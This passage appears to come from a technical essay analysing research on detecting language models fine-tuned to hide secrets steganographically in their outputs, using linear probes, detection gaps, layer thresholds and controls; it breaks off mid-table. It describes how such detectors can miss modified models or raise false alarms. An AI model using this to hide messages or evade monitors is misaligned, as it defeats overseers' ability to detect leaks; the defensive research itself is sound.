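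The number of examples matters too. Because the regression chooses 256 weights per target from only 800 examples, the weights contain errors, which add noise to every prediction. Suppose the best possible linear probe could explain a share r of the variance in the secret embedding, which would give a cosine of about √r. If the components are normally distributed and the penalty has no effect, the noise amounts to about 0.47 times the unexplained variance (256/542), and the expected cosine on new secrets is

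r / √(r + 0.47(1 − r))

A probe that would reach a cosine of 0.50 with unlimited examples scores about 0.32 with 800. A measured cosine of 0.51 implies an r of about 0.43, and a cosine of about 0.65 with unlimited examples. On these assumptions, the activations of that Ministral model contain more information about the secret than one letter in four would give.

On the secrets used for fitting, the error is in the opposite direction, and the cosine is too high. Least squares with 256 random columns explains about 256/800 = 32% of the variance in any set of targets, which gives a cosine of about 0.57. A probe fitted to noise would therefore score higher on its fitting data than that Ministral model did on new secrets.

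### From a cosine to a named secret

The cosine measures how close a prediction is to the truth, but recovering the password requires finding which secret the prediction is closest to. The defender can build the embedding of each of the 456,976 possible secrets and pick the one that best matches the prediction, which takes a computer a moment. An even quicker method is to convert the prediction back into four blocks of 4,096 numbers and find the closest letter for each block, which takes only 4 × 26 = 104 comparisons.

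Neither paper reports such a search or the share of letters that the probe gets right. Their exact-match rates measure how often the text itself carries the whole secret, not how well the embedding probe performs. So the published results show that the activations contain information about the secret in linear form, but not how often a defender could use it to identify the secret.

An average cosine of 0.51 is compatible with very different rates of finding the right secret. If the probe recovers one letter exactly and nothing of the rest, a search will find the secret once in 17,576 attempts. The prediction could instead be a copy of the whole secret embedding with random error spread evenly over all 100 dimensions. In that case, if the letter embeddings are equally spaced, the nearest letter would be right about 83% of the time and the whole secret a little under half of the time.

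The errors of a search would mostly be near misses. The 100 secrets that differ from the true one in a single letter would have an average cosine of about 0.38 with the blurred prediction, close enough to the true secret's 0.51 for one of them to outscore it fairly often. Unrelated secrets are a less serious problem, because their cosines would be around 0, give or take 0.1, and the true secret would score well above most of them. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that cosine rankings become unstable in high dimensions because the scores of unrelated items crowd into a narrow band around zero, but the true secret's score would be well outside that band.

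None of this is essential for detection, because the defender only wants to know whether the secrets are easier to read from the modified model than from its base. An average cosine can show that even if the probe never identifies a secret correctly. Letter accuracy would still be useful, because its chance level is 1/26 (3.8%) regardless of the shape of the embedding space, and because the defender could use it to measure how much a prediction reveals.

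### How the score changes from layer to layer

In the first paper, modified models have higher embedding scores than their base models mainly at the last of the four measured layers. The difference is less pronounced than for bit accuracy and, as with the bit probes, least clear for Ministral with full fine-tuning. That model scored slightly below its base in the masked test, so Westphal and colleagues' claim that embedding recovery at the last layer succeeds "in all cases" seems too strong.

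The embedding probe separates modified models from their bases even under the scheme that uses embeddings for both steps, where bit accuracy showed no jump. A mismatch between the bit labels and the code the model learned could explain this, because the embedding probe uses the letters as labels and so doesn't depend on the code. This result doesn't prove a mismatch, though, because the probe could also be picking up information about the secret that is unrelated to the code.

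The follow-up repeats the measurement on five models trained with LoRA: Llama 8B, Ministral 8B, Phi-4 14B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. In all five, the modified model scores well above the base model across the layers, with a particularly large gap at the last one. Ridge regression gave its weakest result on Qwen3 14B, whose score was not above the base model's range at every layer. It therefore did not meet the paper's strict detection rule, though a small neural network fitted to the same components did detect it.

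The smaller separation in the first paper could occur even if the activations contain as much of the message as the bit probes suggest, because a linear probe can't fully convert bits into letters. In ASCII, five bits differ between lower-case letters, while the letters' embeddings vary in up to 25 directions. A linear function of five bits can account for at most five of those directions. If the embeddings vary equally in all 25, a probe given only the bits, all perfectly readable, would reach a cosine of only √(5/25) = 0.45, even with unlimited examples. For the eight-bit embedding code, the limit would be √(8/25) = 0.57.

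The two probes also use different activations. A bit probe gets a single position, which at early layers contains little about the token the model is about to choose. The embedding probe gets all 32 positions at once. By the last position, the model has taken its first 31 output tokens back in as input, and in a modified model those tokens carry the message. Their embeddings are present from the first layer on, so part of the embedding probe's score could come from the model's own text, even at layers where the next token is not yet determined.

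A defender could check this by fitting the same regression to the embeddings of the output tokens alone, without any of the model's later computations. If this text-only version scored as high as the probe, the activations would add nothing beyond a linear reading of the text. Any gap between the two scores would show how much more readable the secret is inside the model than in its output. Neither paper reports this comparison.

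## What it means that a secret can be read from the activations

When a probe recovers a password from a model's activations, the conclusion that the model is leaking the password combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Presence: the activations determine the secret | Different secrets always give different activations |
| Readability: a linear function of the activations predicts the secret | A linear probe beats chance on new secrets |
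| Use: the model's output depends on the readable part of the activations | Changing that part changes the output |
| Transmission: somebody who sees only the text can recover the secret | A decoder works on the text alone |

A secret can be present without being readable, readable without being used, and used without being sent.

### Presence

A model that has read a secret almost certainly has it in its activations afterwards. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts give different activations at the last token position with probability one. The proof covers transformers that process text from left to right, such as Llama and Qwen. It assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, that all the model's operations are smooth, and that training takes a finite number of gradient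 descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof looks at the squared distance between the activations for two prompts s and s′, as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different activations is enough to rule out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting, for instance by having an attention head pick out the first token that differs. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the activations coincide. Gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without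 any, so the result still holds after training.

Developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the result to other optimizers under mild conditions. Someone would have to build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

Real computers also round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked directly for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose activations are less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took ten prompts with very similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among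 343 billion pairs. Storing the weights with only 4 bits each also produced none. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports that rounding the activations themselves to 4 bits produced some collisions, mostly in the deeper layers.

If a four-letter secret can be read from the activations, they contain all 18.8 bits (log₂ 456,976) of information about which secret is in the prompt. But the base model's activations contain the same information, so testing whether it is present can't distinguish the two models.

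Someone with the activations and the model's weights can even recover the prompt. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues does this one token at a time, running the model on candidate tokens and checking whether the resulting activation matches the recorded one. On GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller model, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

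Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also attacked GPT-2, but they searched among continuous vectors and chose a token only at the end of each search. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search that checked more candidates. Most of the failures were common function words, and they recovered words with more content almost perfectly.

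Both methods need the activations at every position of the prompt, and both use the model to check guesses. So they show that the activations contain the information, but not that a simple function can extract it, and especially not from the positions where the model writes its answer.

### From presence to readability

A number can identify a secret even when a linear probe can't read the secret from it. Suppose a model stored each four-letter secret as its place in alphabetical order, from 0 for "aaaa" to 456,975 for "zzzz". A linear probe could estimate the first letter very well, because the number rises steadily with it. The probe would learn practically nothing about the fourth letter, which runs through the whole alphabet every 26 steps. If the secrets were numbered in a shuffled order instead, the probe would fail on all four letters, though each number would still identify one secret.

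Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use a similar example, in which each sentence gets its own integer, to argue that ordinary information theory measures the wrong thing for probes. They rely on a definition from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which limits the reader to a family V of functions, such as all linear probes. The reader's remaining uncertainty about the secret S, given the activations R, is

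H_V(S | R) = inf E[−log f[R](S)]

where the infimum is over all f in V, and f[R](S) is the probability that f gives to the true secret. The *usable information* is the amount by which the activations reduce this uncertainty:

I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, which is 18.8 bits for both models. If V contains only linear probes, it can be anything from 0 to 18.8 bits and can differ between the two models.

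Computation can increase usable information, for example by decrypting a message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) applies this idea to language models that hide messages. Fine-tuning can therefore make a secret more readable without adding any information about it, and a linear probe can detect this change.

### Readable secrets in unmodified models

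A high probe score doesn't prove that anybody modified the model. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN into the instructions of an ordinary Qwen3-8B, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. They fitted a linear probe for each digit to the activations at the first token of the answer, using 90 PINs, and tested the probes on 30 new ones.

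The best probe for the first digit was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best probes for the four digits averaged about 80%, so if their errors were independent, they would recover all four digits of roughly 40% of PINs. The first-digit probe reached 100% on a smaller model, Phi-3.5-Mini, which, like the first model, had not been trained to hide anything.

The controls show that the probes were reading the PIN. Without a PIN in the prompt, accuracy was 4.2%, below the 10% expected by chance. Nothing distinguished one case from another, so the probe may have given nearly the same digit every time and been right only as often as that digit appeared in the test PINs. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 13.5%, perhaps because some digits were more common than others.

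The accuracy of 97.8% is less precise than it looks. No whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 97.8% (29 would be 96.7%), so the researchers must have tested several activations per PIN. Their 95% confidence interval, 95.9% to 98.9%, fits a test on roughly 415 activations, or about 14 per PIN. But activations from the same PIN are not independent evidence of how well the probe works on new PINs. If each PIN counted once and 29 were right, the interval would be about 83% to 99%. The researchers also report the probe that scored best on the test PINs out of several they tried, which biases the reported accuracy upward. These problems are not large enough to bring the true accuracy close to 10%.

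These scores are much better than those of the base models in the steganography experiments. One possible reason is that the task makes the model attend to the PIN, because it has to write numbers while avoiding a particular one. The probe also reads from a different position here, the very start of the answer.

The choice of prompts alone can raise a base model's score. In one test in the follow-up paper, Westphal and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the secret. They report that even the base model then revealed "substantial information" about the secret, though they show the scores only in a graph.

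This result makes sense because varied instructions can take up many of the embedding probe's 256 principal components. With one fixed prompt, only the secret varies in the input, so more of the components can reflect it. This makes the secret easier to read even though the model hasn't changed.

Westphal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a base model's activations encode the whole secret, but their theory assumes that the secret's effect on the activations is too small to detect. Their probes detected it in the fixed-prompt test, so the assumption does not hold in that setting.

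### What control experiments can rule out

Researchers who study how models represent grammar have argued for years about what a good probe score means. Hewitt and Liang found that subtracting a probe's accuracy on random labels changed which layer of ELMo looked better. Probes labeled parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, 97.2% against 96.6%. But they also memorized random labels more easily from the first layer, so after subtraction the second layer scored higher, with 31.4 points against 26.0. A comparison between layers can therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the input from each layer.

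*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, whose first author, Tiago Pimentel, later co-wrote the follow-up paper on hidden secrets, rejects Hewitt and Liang's distinction between reading a representation and learning the task. If every sentence has its own activations, they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A probe q can only give a lower bound on this information,

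I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where T is the property, such as a part of speech, and H_q is the probe's average log loss. A better probe gives a tighter bound, hence the paper's preference for complex probes. But a perfect probe would then measure a fact about language, and nothing about the model in particular.

The paper also criticizes control tasks for penalizing memorization, since memorizing words is part of knowing a language. This objection matters less for secrets, because a defender isn't trying to find out whether the model knows a language.

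Another reason to use weak probes for detection is that a perfect probe would recover every secret from both models, so its results would not differ between them. Pimentel and colleagues concede that activations may make information easier to extract, and they call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

Several papers have tried to settle the dispute. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A secret that needs a complicated probe or many examples then counts as harder to read, even if the final accuracy is the same. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative largely agree about which probes are best, at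 least for parts of speech in three languages.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's score on random labels measures only what the probe itself learns. The paper's method, which prompts the model for the labels, reached 74.5% on a random-label task, although other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. If each word always gets the same random label, activations that identify the word already contain most of what the task needs. The same would apply if the labels were an invented code for a secret's letters.

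Shuffling whole secrets among the answers avoids this problem, because no rule then connects a letter to its label. The PIN probe scored 97.8%, against 13.5% with shuffled secrets, which rules out chance and overfitting. But shuffling can't show whether a secret is readable because of tampering or because it was in the prompt.

Probes can also take their answers from visible text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability. Removing the text that gave the behavior away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

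They also trained models to show the behavior without ever mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. The sandbagging probe's AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

A probe for secrets has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because the secret it predicts is text in the prompt. The defender can't filter out the secret, since the model would then have nothing to send. But the defender can use Hewitt and colleagues' method to account for the model's answer, which may also contain the secret.

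They fit one probe to a baseline alone and another to the baseline and the activations together, then take the difference between their scores. Here, the baseline would be the embeddings of the output tokens. This is better than comparing a probe on the text alone with a probe on the activations alone. Suppose the text reveals two letters of a secret and the activations reveal the other two. Each of those probes would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so the difference between them would be zero. A probe on both would reach 1, and the increase from 0.71 would show that the activations add information.

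Hewitt and colleagues found a real case of this in RoBERTa, another language model. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when they used simple subtraction, but when they used the combined probe, only the part already available in the word embeddings faded.

### From readability to use

A model may not use everything a probe can read. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where one property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. A secret may be readable for a similar reason, because attention carries information forward from the prompt whether or not the answer needs it. Barez and colleagues also warn that later layers may never use what a probe finds, so they don't count probing alone as an explanation of how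 a model works.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Belinkov discusses work by Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly fitted linear probes for a property and removed the directions the probes found. The probes' accuracy poorly predicted how much the removal hurt the model's performance. More encouragingly, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject was singular or plural to adjust the activations, and the model did better on sentences testing subject-verb agreement.

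More recent experiments also give reason to doubt that a model uses everything a probe can read from its activations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the network's activations, but removing the directions the probes used had about as much effect as removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation using only a few of many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

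A probe may also read something that the model uses only for its next few words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer, where a probe may seem to reveal the final answer early. Swapping activations between runs often changed the answer that the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. Pushing activations along the direction that the probe used changed none of 400 answers, even at the position where it should have worked, so the paper treats that test as uninterpretable.

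Bhardwaj and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model uses a secret. They subtracted the average activation without a PIN from the average with one, and added the difference while the model wrote numbers with no PIN in its prompt. Then they measured how often they could use those numbers to pick the PIN from a few candidates. Adding the difference raised this rate by up to 80 percentage points. Removing the same direction when the PIN was in the prompt lowered it by up to 50 points.

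But these are the largest effects among many combinations of PINs, layers and strengths. Both occurred at layer 20, with different PINs, and the average effect over all combinations was about zero. The researchers treat the results as evidence that some directions can matter, not as a reliable way to control what the model reveals. The direction they changed also came from comparing prompts with and without a PIN, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information the digit probes read.

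The follow-up by Westphal and colleagues includes no experiment of this kind. One could take the activations from an answer with one secret, insert them into an answer with a different one, and check whether the hidden bits change to match. The result would be trivial at the last layer, but at the middle layers the experiment could show where the model turns letters into bits. Such experiments take more work than fitting a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that methods for finding causes need more specialized data, such as pairs of examples that differ only in the property of interest.

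### From use to transmission, and why a raw score is not enough

A model may use a secret but reveal almost nothing about it in its output. For example, a bank's assistant might compare the PIN a customer enters with the one in its prompt. Its answer depends on the secret, and an intervention on the right activations would change "incorrect" to "correct". But an observer who sees one wrong attempt rejected can rule out only one of 10,000 PINs, and so learns about 0.00014 of the PIN's 13.3 bits. Showing that the output transmits the secret requires recovering it from the text, as an attacker would.

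A defender who doesn't know the code can't do this directly and has to infer it from readability. A fixed threshold for the probe score would work poorly. Almost any threshold would flag unmodified Qwen3-8B on the first digit of a PIN, while the modified Ministral model's cosine similarity of 0.51 looks suspicious only next to the base models' lower scores.

The defender therefore needs a baseline, most naturally the same model before the suspected modification. The detection gap is the difference between the two models' probe scores. Both models have to get the same prompts and secrets, and the probes have to read the same layers and positions, because the fixed-prompt test shows that changing the prompts alone can make a secret more readable in an unmodified model.

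## Comparing the modified model with its base model

At a single layer ℓ, the detection gap is

Δ_ℓ = q_ℓ(modified) − q_ℓ(base)

where q_ℓ is the bit accuracy or cosine similarity on new secrets. An untouched copy of the base model should have a gap of about zero, and a model that hides secrets should have a positive one.

### From a gap to a hidden message

The argument that a positive gap reveals a hidden message has five steps:

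1. Both models read the same secrets in the same prompts, so their activations contain the same information about them.
2. The defender fits the same kind of probe afresh to each model, with the same settings and number of examples. Each score therefore measures how easily this kind of probe can read the secret in that model.
3. If the scores differ by more than the noise, the secret is easier to read in one model than in the other.
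4. The models differ only in the extra training, so the training caused the difference.
5. Training has this effect only if it teaches the model to put the secret into its answers.

Fitting a new probe to the modified model matters because fine-tuning can change the direction in which a model represents something. A probe fitted to the base model might fail on the modified model even if the secret were just as readable there.

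In terms of usable information, the uncertainty about the secret before anyone looks at the activations is the same for both models, so it cancels out:

I_V(R_mod → S) − I_V(R_base → S) = H_V(S | R_base) − H_V(S | R_mod)

The gap in usable information is therefore how much lower a linear probe's uncertainty about the hidden information is with the modified model's activations than with the base model's. Bit accuracy and cosine similarity are rough proxies for this gap.

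Noise is a minor problem for large gaps. If the cosine varies by about 0.1 from secret to secret, a gap measured on 200 test secrets has a margin of error of about ±0.02. Westphal and colleagues fit three embedding probes per layer to get a confidence interval. This interval reflects how much the score varies between fits, but not how much it would vary if the attacker retrained the model.

The fourth and fifth steps are weaker. Each model writes its own answer, and the probe reads activations that depend on that answer, so the models may differ in more than their training. Innocent training might also make a string in the prompt easier for a probe to recover. For example, a company could fine-tune a model to copy order numbers from customers' emails into its replies, which might also make a four-letter code more prominent in the activations.

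### Unfamiliar prompts and mixed training

The first paper tests its probes on prompts unlike the training data, and bit accuracy at the last layer is still 35 to 40 points higher for most modified models than for their bases. The gap is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the training prompts. But a defender can expect a gap only if the model still tries to send the secret, which depends on how the attacker trained it. The table gives the share of secrets that Westphal and colleagues recovered in full from the models' text for three kinds of prompts.

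| Training | Wikipedia summaries | Helpful instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summaries, LoRA | 29–48% | 2–39% | 2–45% |
| Wikipedia summaries, full fine-tuning | 46–75% | 0–23% | 0–29% |
| Helpful instructions, either method | 0–5% | 17–78% | 11–61% |

Models trained on helpful instructions sent almost nothing intact when asked to summarize Wikipedia passages. A defender who tested them only with such passages might find no gap between them and their base models, and wrongly clear them. Some LoRA models trained on Wikipedia did slightly better on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, such as a Ministral model that went from 36% to 41%. A defender should therefore try several styles of prompt, because they can't tell from the suspect model in advance which one will work.

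Westphal and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of hidden-message examples and ordinary instructions. An attacker would have good reason to do this, because a model trained only to hide messages gets worse at tasks that need exact symbols or formatting, and users might notice. The bit probes still reached at least 96% in 15 of 16 cases, although the ordinary examples could have weakened the internal signal. For one Llama model, the cosine similarity was 0.51, compared with 0.18 for its base.

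This gap of 0.33 is more than 30 times its standard error. If the assumptions used earlier to correct for the small number of examples hold, a linear probe could explain about 13% of the variance in the secret embedding from the base model's activations and about 43% from the modified model's.

The 16 cases cover two models, both fine-tuning methods and all four schemes, so four of them use embeddings for both steps. At least three of those four must have reached 96%, although bit accuracy showed no jump under this scheme in the earlier test, so the scheme alone doesn't explain the earlier failure. This fits the suspicion that the labels in that test didn't match the code the models had learned, but the change in training could also explain the improvement.

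The base Llama model's score varied between tests, from 0.18 here to 0.34 to 0.35 in the test with masked messages. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the prompts or from the answers it wrote.

One possible reason is that the two training sets present the secret differently, and the probe prompts copy their formats. In one format the secret follows the instruction, while the other includes a system message telling the model never to mention it. Without that message, an unmodified model might repeat the secret in its answer, where a probe could read it. This would raise the base score and shrink the gap. Whatever the reason, a threshold based on the prompts that gave 0.18 would flag the base model on the prompts that gave 0.34.

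### What "up to 33%" refers to

In the first paper's best-known detection result, probes detect the secret with "up to 33% higher accuracy" in modified models than in base models. It is unclear which measurement the 33% refers to.

The figure of 33 is most naturally read as percentage points of bit accuracy. But scores of 95–100% and about 60% differ by 35 to 40 points, and in the test with masked messages, one Ministral model scored 99% against its base's 64%, a difference of 35 points. If 33 is supposed to be the maximum, these results exceed it. A relative increase of 33% fits worse, because it would raise a base score of 60–67% to only 80–89%.

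The cosines of 0.51 and 0.18 differ by exactly 0.33, but cosine similarity and accuracy are different measures, and the match may be a coincidence.

On the first author's website, Westphal and colleagues describe the same figure as an improvement over "traditional steganalysis approaches", meaning tests that look for hidden messages in the text. The paper doesn't support this description, because it reports how much fine-tuning changes the models' perplexity and output probabilities but doesn't use these measures as a detector or calculate their accuracy. They probably intended the comparison with base models, which appears in the abstract, introduction and conclusion. The individual scores are a better guide to the size of the effect than the headline figure.

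### A threshold for every layer

In the follow-up, Westphal and colleagues use the gap to decide whether to flag a model. They fit probes to the base model repeatedly to get a range of scores at each of the four layers, and set each layer's threshold at the 95th percentile. The base model's own score would exceed each layer's threshold 5% of the time. They flag a model only if its scores exceed the thresholds at all four layers.

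The main text instead describes the threshold as the edge of the base model's 95% band. If the band leaves out 2.5% at each end, the rate per layer is 2.5%, which makes the rule even stricter.

The table shows the verdicts of the embedding probe (the ridge regression) on models not yet trained to evade it. It also shows how well the models' text carried the message and how much their average score on six standard tests changed.

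| Model | Bit accuracy of the text | Exact match | Change on standard tests (points) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 96.8% | 40.0% | −1.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4% | 52.5% | −3.7 | Yes |
| Ministral 8B | 97.6% | 61.5% | −6.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.8% | 51.5% | −1.3 | No |
| Phi-4 14B | 96.8% | 37.5% | −0.8 | Yes |

The probe flagged four of the five modified models. The one it missed, Qwen3 14B, had the highest bit accuracy, so a weak message can't explain the miss. Phi-4 sent the fewest secrets intact and its scores on standard tests fell the least, yet the probe flagged it. Five models are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such models, the 95% confidence interval would run from 28% to 99%.

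Westphal and colleagues say they chose a strict rule because false alarms have serious consequences, and they mention flagging on any layer or on a majority of layers as alternatives. The choice greatly affects the overall false-alarm rate. If each of four independent layers has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

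| Rule | False alarms if layers are independent | False alarms if layers always agree | Chance of catching a signal that exists only at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer | 18.5% | 5% | Near 100% |
| At least three layers | 0.05% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Every layer | 0.0006% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Last layer only | 5% | 5% | Near 100% |

The final column is calculated assuming that the last layer always exceeds its threshold and that each of the other three does so independently 5% of the time.

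The layers are far from independent, because each one adds to the activation from the layer before, and the probes at all four layers predict the same secrets from runs on the same text. The actual false-alarm rates should therefore lie between those in the two columns, and the every-layer rule produces false alarms more often than once in 160,000. A defender who prefers to flag on any layer could lower the false-alarm rate at each layer to 1.25%, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the layers are related.

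However, such a threshold takes many runs to estimate. Even the 95th percentile needs about 19 runs of the base model, since a new run scores higher than all *n* earlier ones with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The follow-up doesn't report how many runs it used.

The every-layer rule also fits poorly with the first paper, where the signal is mainly at the last layer. Westphal and colleagues tell lay readers that leaking is "especially visible in the later layers". The rule would almost never flag a model whose middle layers look just like its base model's, however much the two differ at the last layer. Yet it flagged four of the five models in the follow-up, so their scores must have been above the threshold in the earlier layers too.

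One likely reason is that the two papers use different prompts. The follow-up's test prompts are new to the models but use the same chat format as in training, and 37.5–61.5% of secrets appear intact in the output text. In the first paper, many models send much less of the secret on the unfamiliar prompts. If the text contains more of the secret, the embedding probe can read more of it at every layer, because earlier output tokens are part of the model's input.

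For a model like those in the first paper, a defender would do better to test the last layer alone. This test needs only one threshold, set to flag the base model 5% of the time.

### Innocent fine-tuning

The 5% false-alarm rate is how often the untouched base model exceeds its own threshold. But a defender needs to distinguish a model trained to hide secrets from the many models that people fine-tune for ordinary reasons, not from the base model. Neither paper tests any of these ordinary fine-tuned models.

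This is a serious omission. Westphal and colleagues reject traditional tests because innocent fine-tuning also changes a model's text, and the same objection could apply to tests that use activations. In the follow-up, they justify the strict layer rule by the harm of false alarms against innocent fine-tuned models, but setting a threshold doesn't measure how often those false alarms occur.

A threshold based on the base model could be much too tight. In the test with masked messages, the margins of error on the cosines were 0.01 or less, but full fine-tuning lowered Ministral's score by 0.02 to 0.03. So fine-tuning can change the score by more than the margin of error even when it doesn't make the secret easier to read. The score of a model that hides no secret might rise by just as much.

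Suppose innocent fine-tuning shifts a model's score by the same amount at every layer, up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while repeated runs of the base model vary by only 0.005. The every-layer rule would then flag about a third of innocent models. Requiring all four layers to agree helps little here because the shift affects all of them.

A gap of 0.33 would still stand out from shifts of this size. But nobody has measured the shifts, so a defender can't say how large a gap would be suspicious.

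The comparison still lacks a model trained only on the ordinary examples. The mixed-training test shows that ordinary examples don't remove the signal, but every model in that test also learned to hide messages.

#### Controls in related work

Other researchers have included such controls. Westphal and colleagues say their probes were inspired by *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025). Youstra's team fine-tuned separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some on harmless datasets and some on ciphers that disguise harmful requests. They then fitted one linear probe to activations from all the copies to label each prompt harmful or harmless. On three harmless tasks that the probe had not seen, its accuracy was at least 99.6%, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of prompts. This is a false alarm rate per prompt, not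 per model.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of its base to detect whether someone added harmful examples to the training data. As controls, Parekh fine-tuned the same small model on a harmless legal persona and on random tokens. The detector separated models trained on harmful medical advice from clean ones perfectly but did no better than guessing on the two controls, so it responds to something more specific than fine-tuning in general. Parekh also reports a false-alarm rate below 2.5%, but this figure follows from setting the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, not from counting actual errors.

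Comparing a model with clean models can also cause false alarms if the clean models are too much alike. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for backdoors (hidden phrases that make a model misbehave) by comparing a model's weights with those of clean fine-tuned models. The detector had no false alarms on clean models trained with the usual settings. But in a test of six clean models that included other learning rates, it flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms.

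Khilar also found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model ranked the vocabulary similarly (correlation 0.78). Much of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base was therefore common to all fine-tuning. Measuring each token's score against clean fine-tunes recovered a hidden phrase in all three cases, while the raw difference from the base model recovered none. If the same holds for probe scores, a suspect model should be compared with a group of clean fine-tunes and the base model, rather than with the base model alone.

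More powerful tests may also make harmless models look more suspicious. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents examined eight adversarial and five harmless fine-tuned models. Giving the agents more tools raised the risk scores of the adversarial models and of some harmless ones.

#### What a good control would need

For hidden secrets, the closest control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts and secrets, but with ordinary answers. It would encounter the secret's label as often as the modified model does, without learning to send anything. A harder control would be a model trained to use strings from its prompt openly, such as the one that copies order numbers. If this model also had a large gap, then a gap would show that a model attends to the secret, but not necessarily that it is trying to hide it. The defender could settle most such cases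 by reading the model's answers, where the string would appear in plain text.

A convincing control also needs many clean models. If none of *n* clean models is flagged, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n* for large *n*, at 95% confidence. With six models the upper limit is 39%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be too high for screening large numbers of models. Suppose one in 1,000 fine-tuned models contains hidden secrets, and a test catches 80% of those and falsely flags 5% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would contain secrets. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 44% would. A bank that checks one model before installing it can tolerate a higher rate than a website that hosts thousands, since a false alarm only means the bank has to choose another model.

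### Does the gap come from the weights or the text?

In the first paper, each model writes its own answer, so only the modified model gets the encoded secret back as input while it writes. The secret could therefore be easier to recover from the modified model's activations even if both models processed text the same way. This affects the embedding probe, which gets all 32 positions at once, much more than the bit probe.

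To separate the two explanations, a defender can have each model read each model's text. The procedure is:

1. Let both models answer the same prompts, and save the answers.
2. Feed every prompt and saved answer through both models, and record the activations at the same positions. This is called *teacher forcing*, because the model has to follow a given text instead of choosing its own tokens.
3. Fit a fresh probe for each of the four combinations, with the same secrets for fitting and testing.

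Write q(M, T) for the score when model M reads text written by model T, with *b* for the base model and *m* for the modified one. The gap then splits into two parts:

q(m, m) − q(b, b) = [q(m, m) − q(b, m)] + [q(b, m) − q(b, b)]

In the first bracket, both models read the modified model's text, so only the weights differ. In the second, the base model reads both texts, so only the text differs.

The cosines of 0.18 and 0.51 in the table come from the Llama model with mixed training. The other entries are hypothetical and show what each explanation would predict if it alone were true.

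| Model reading | Text written by | Reported cosine | If the text explains everything | If the weights explain everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
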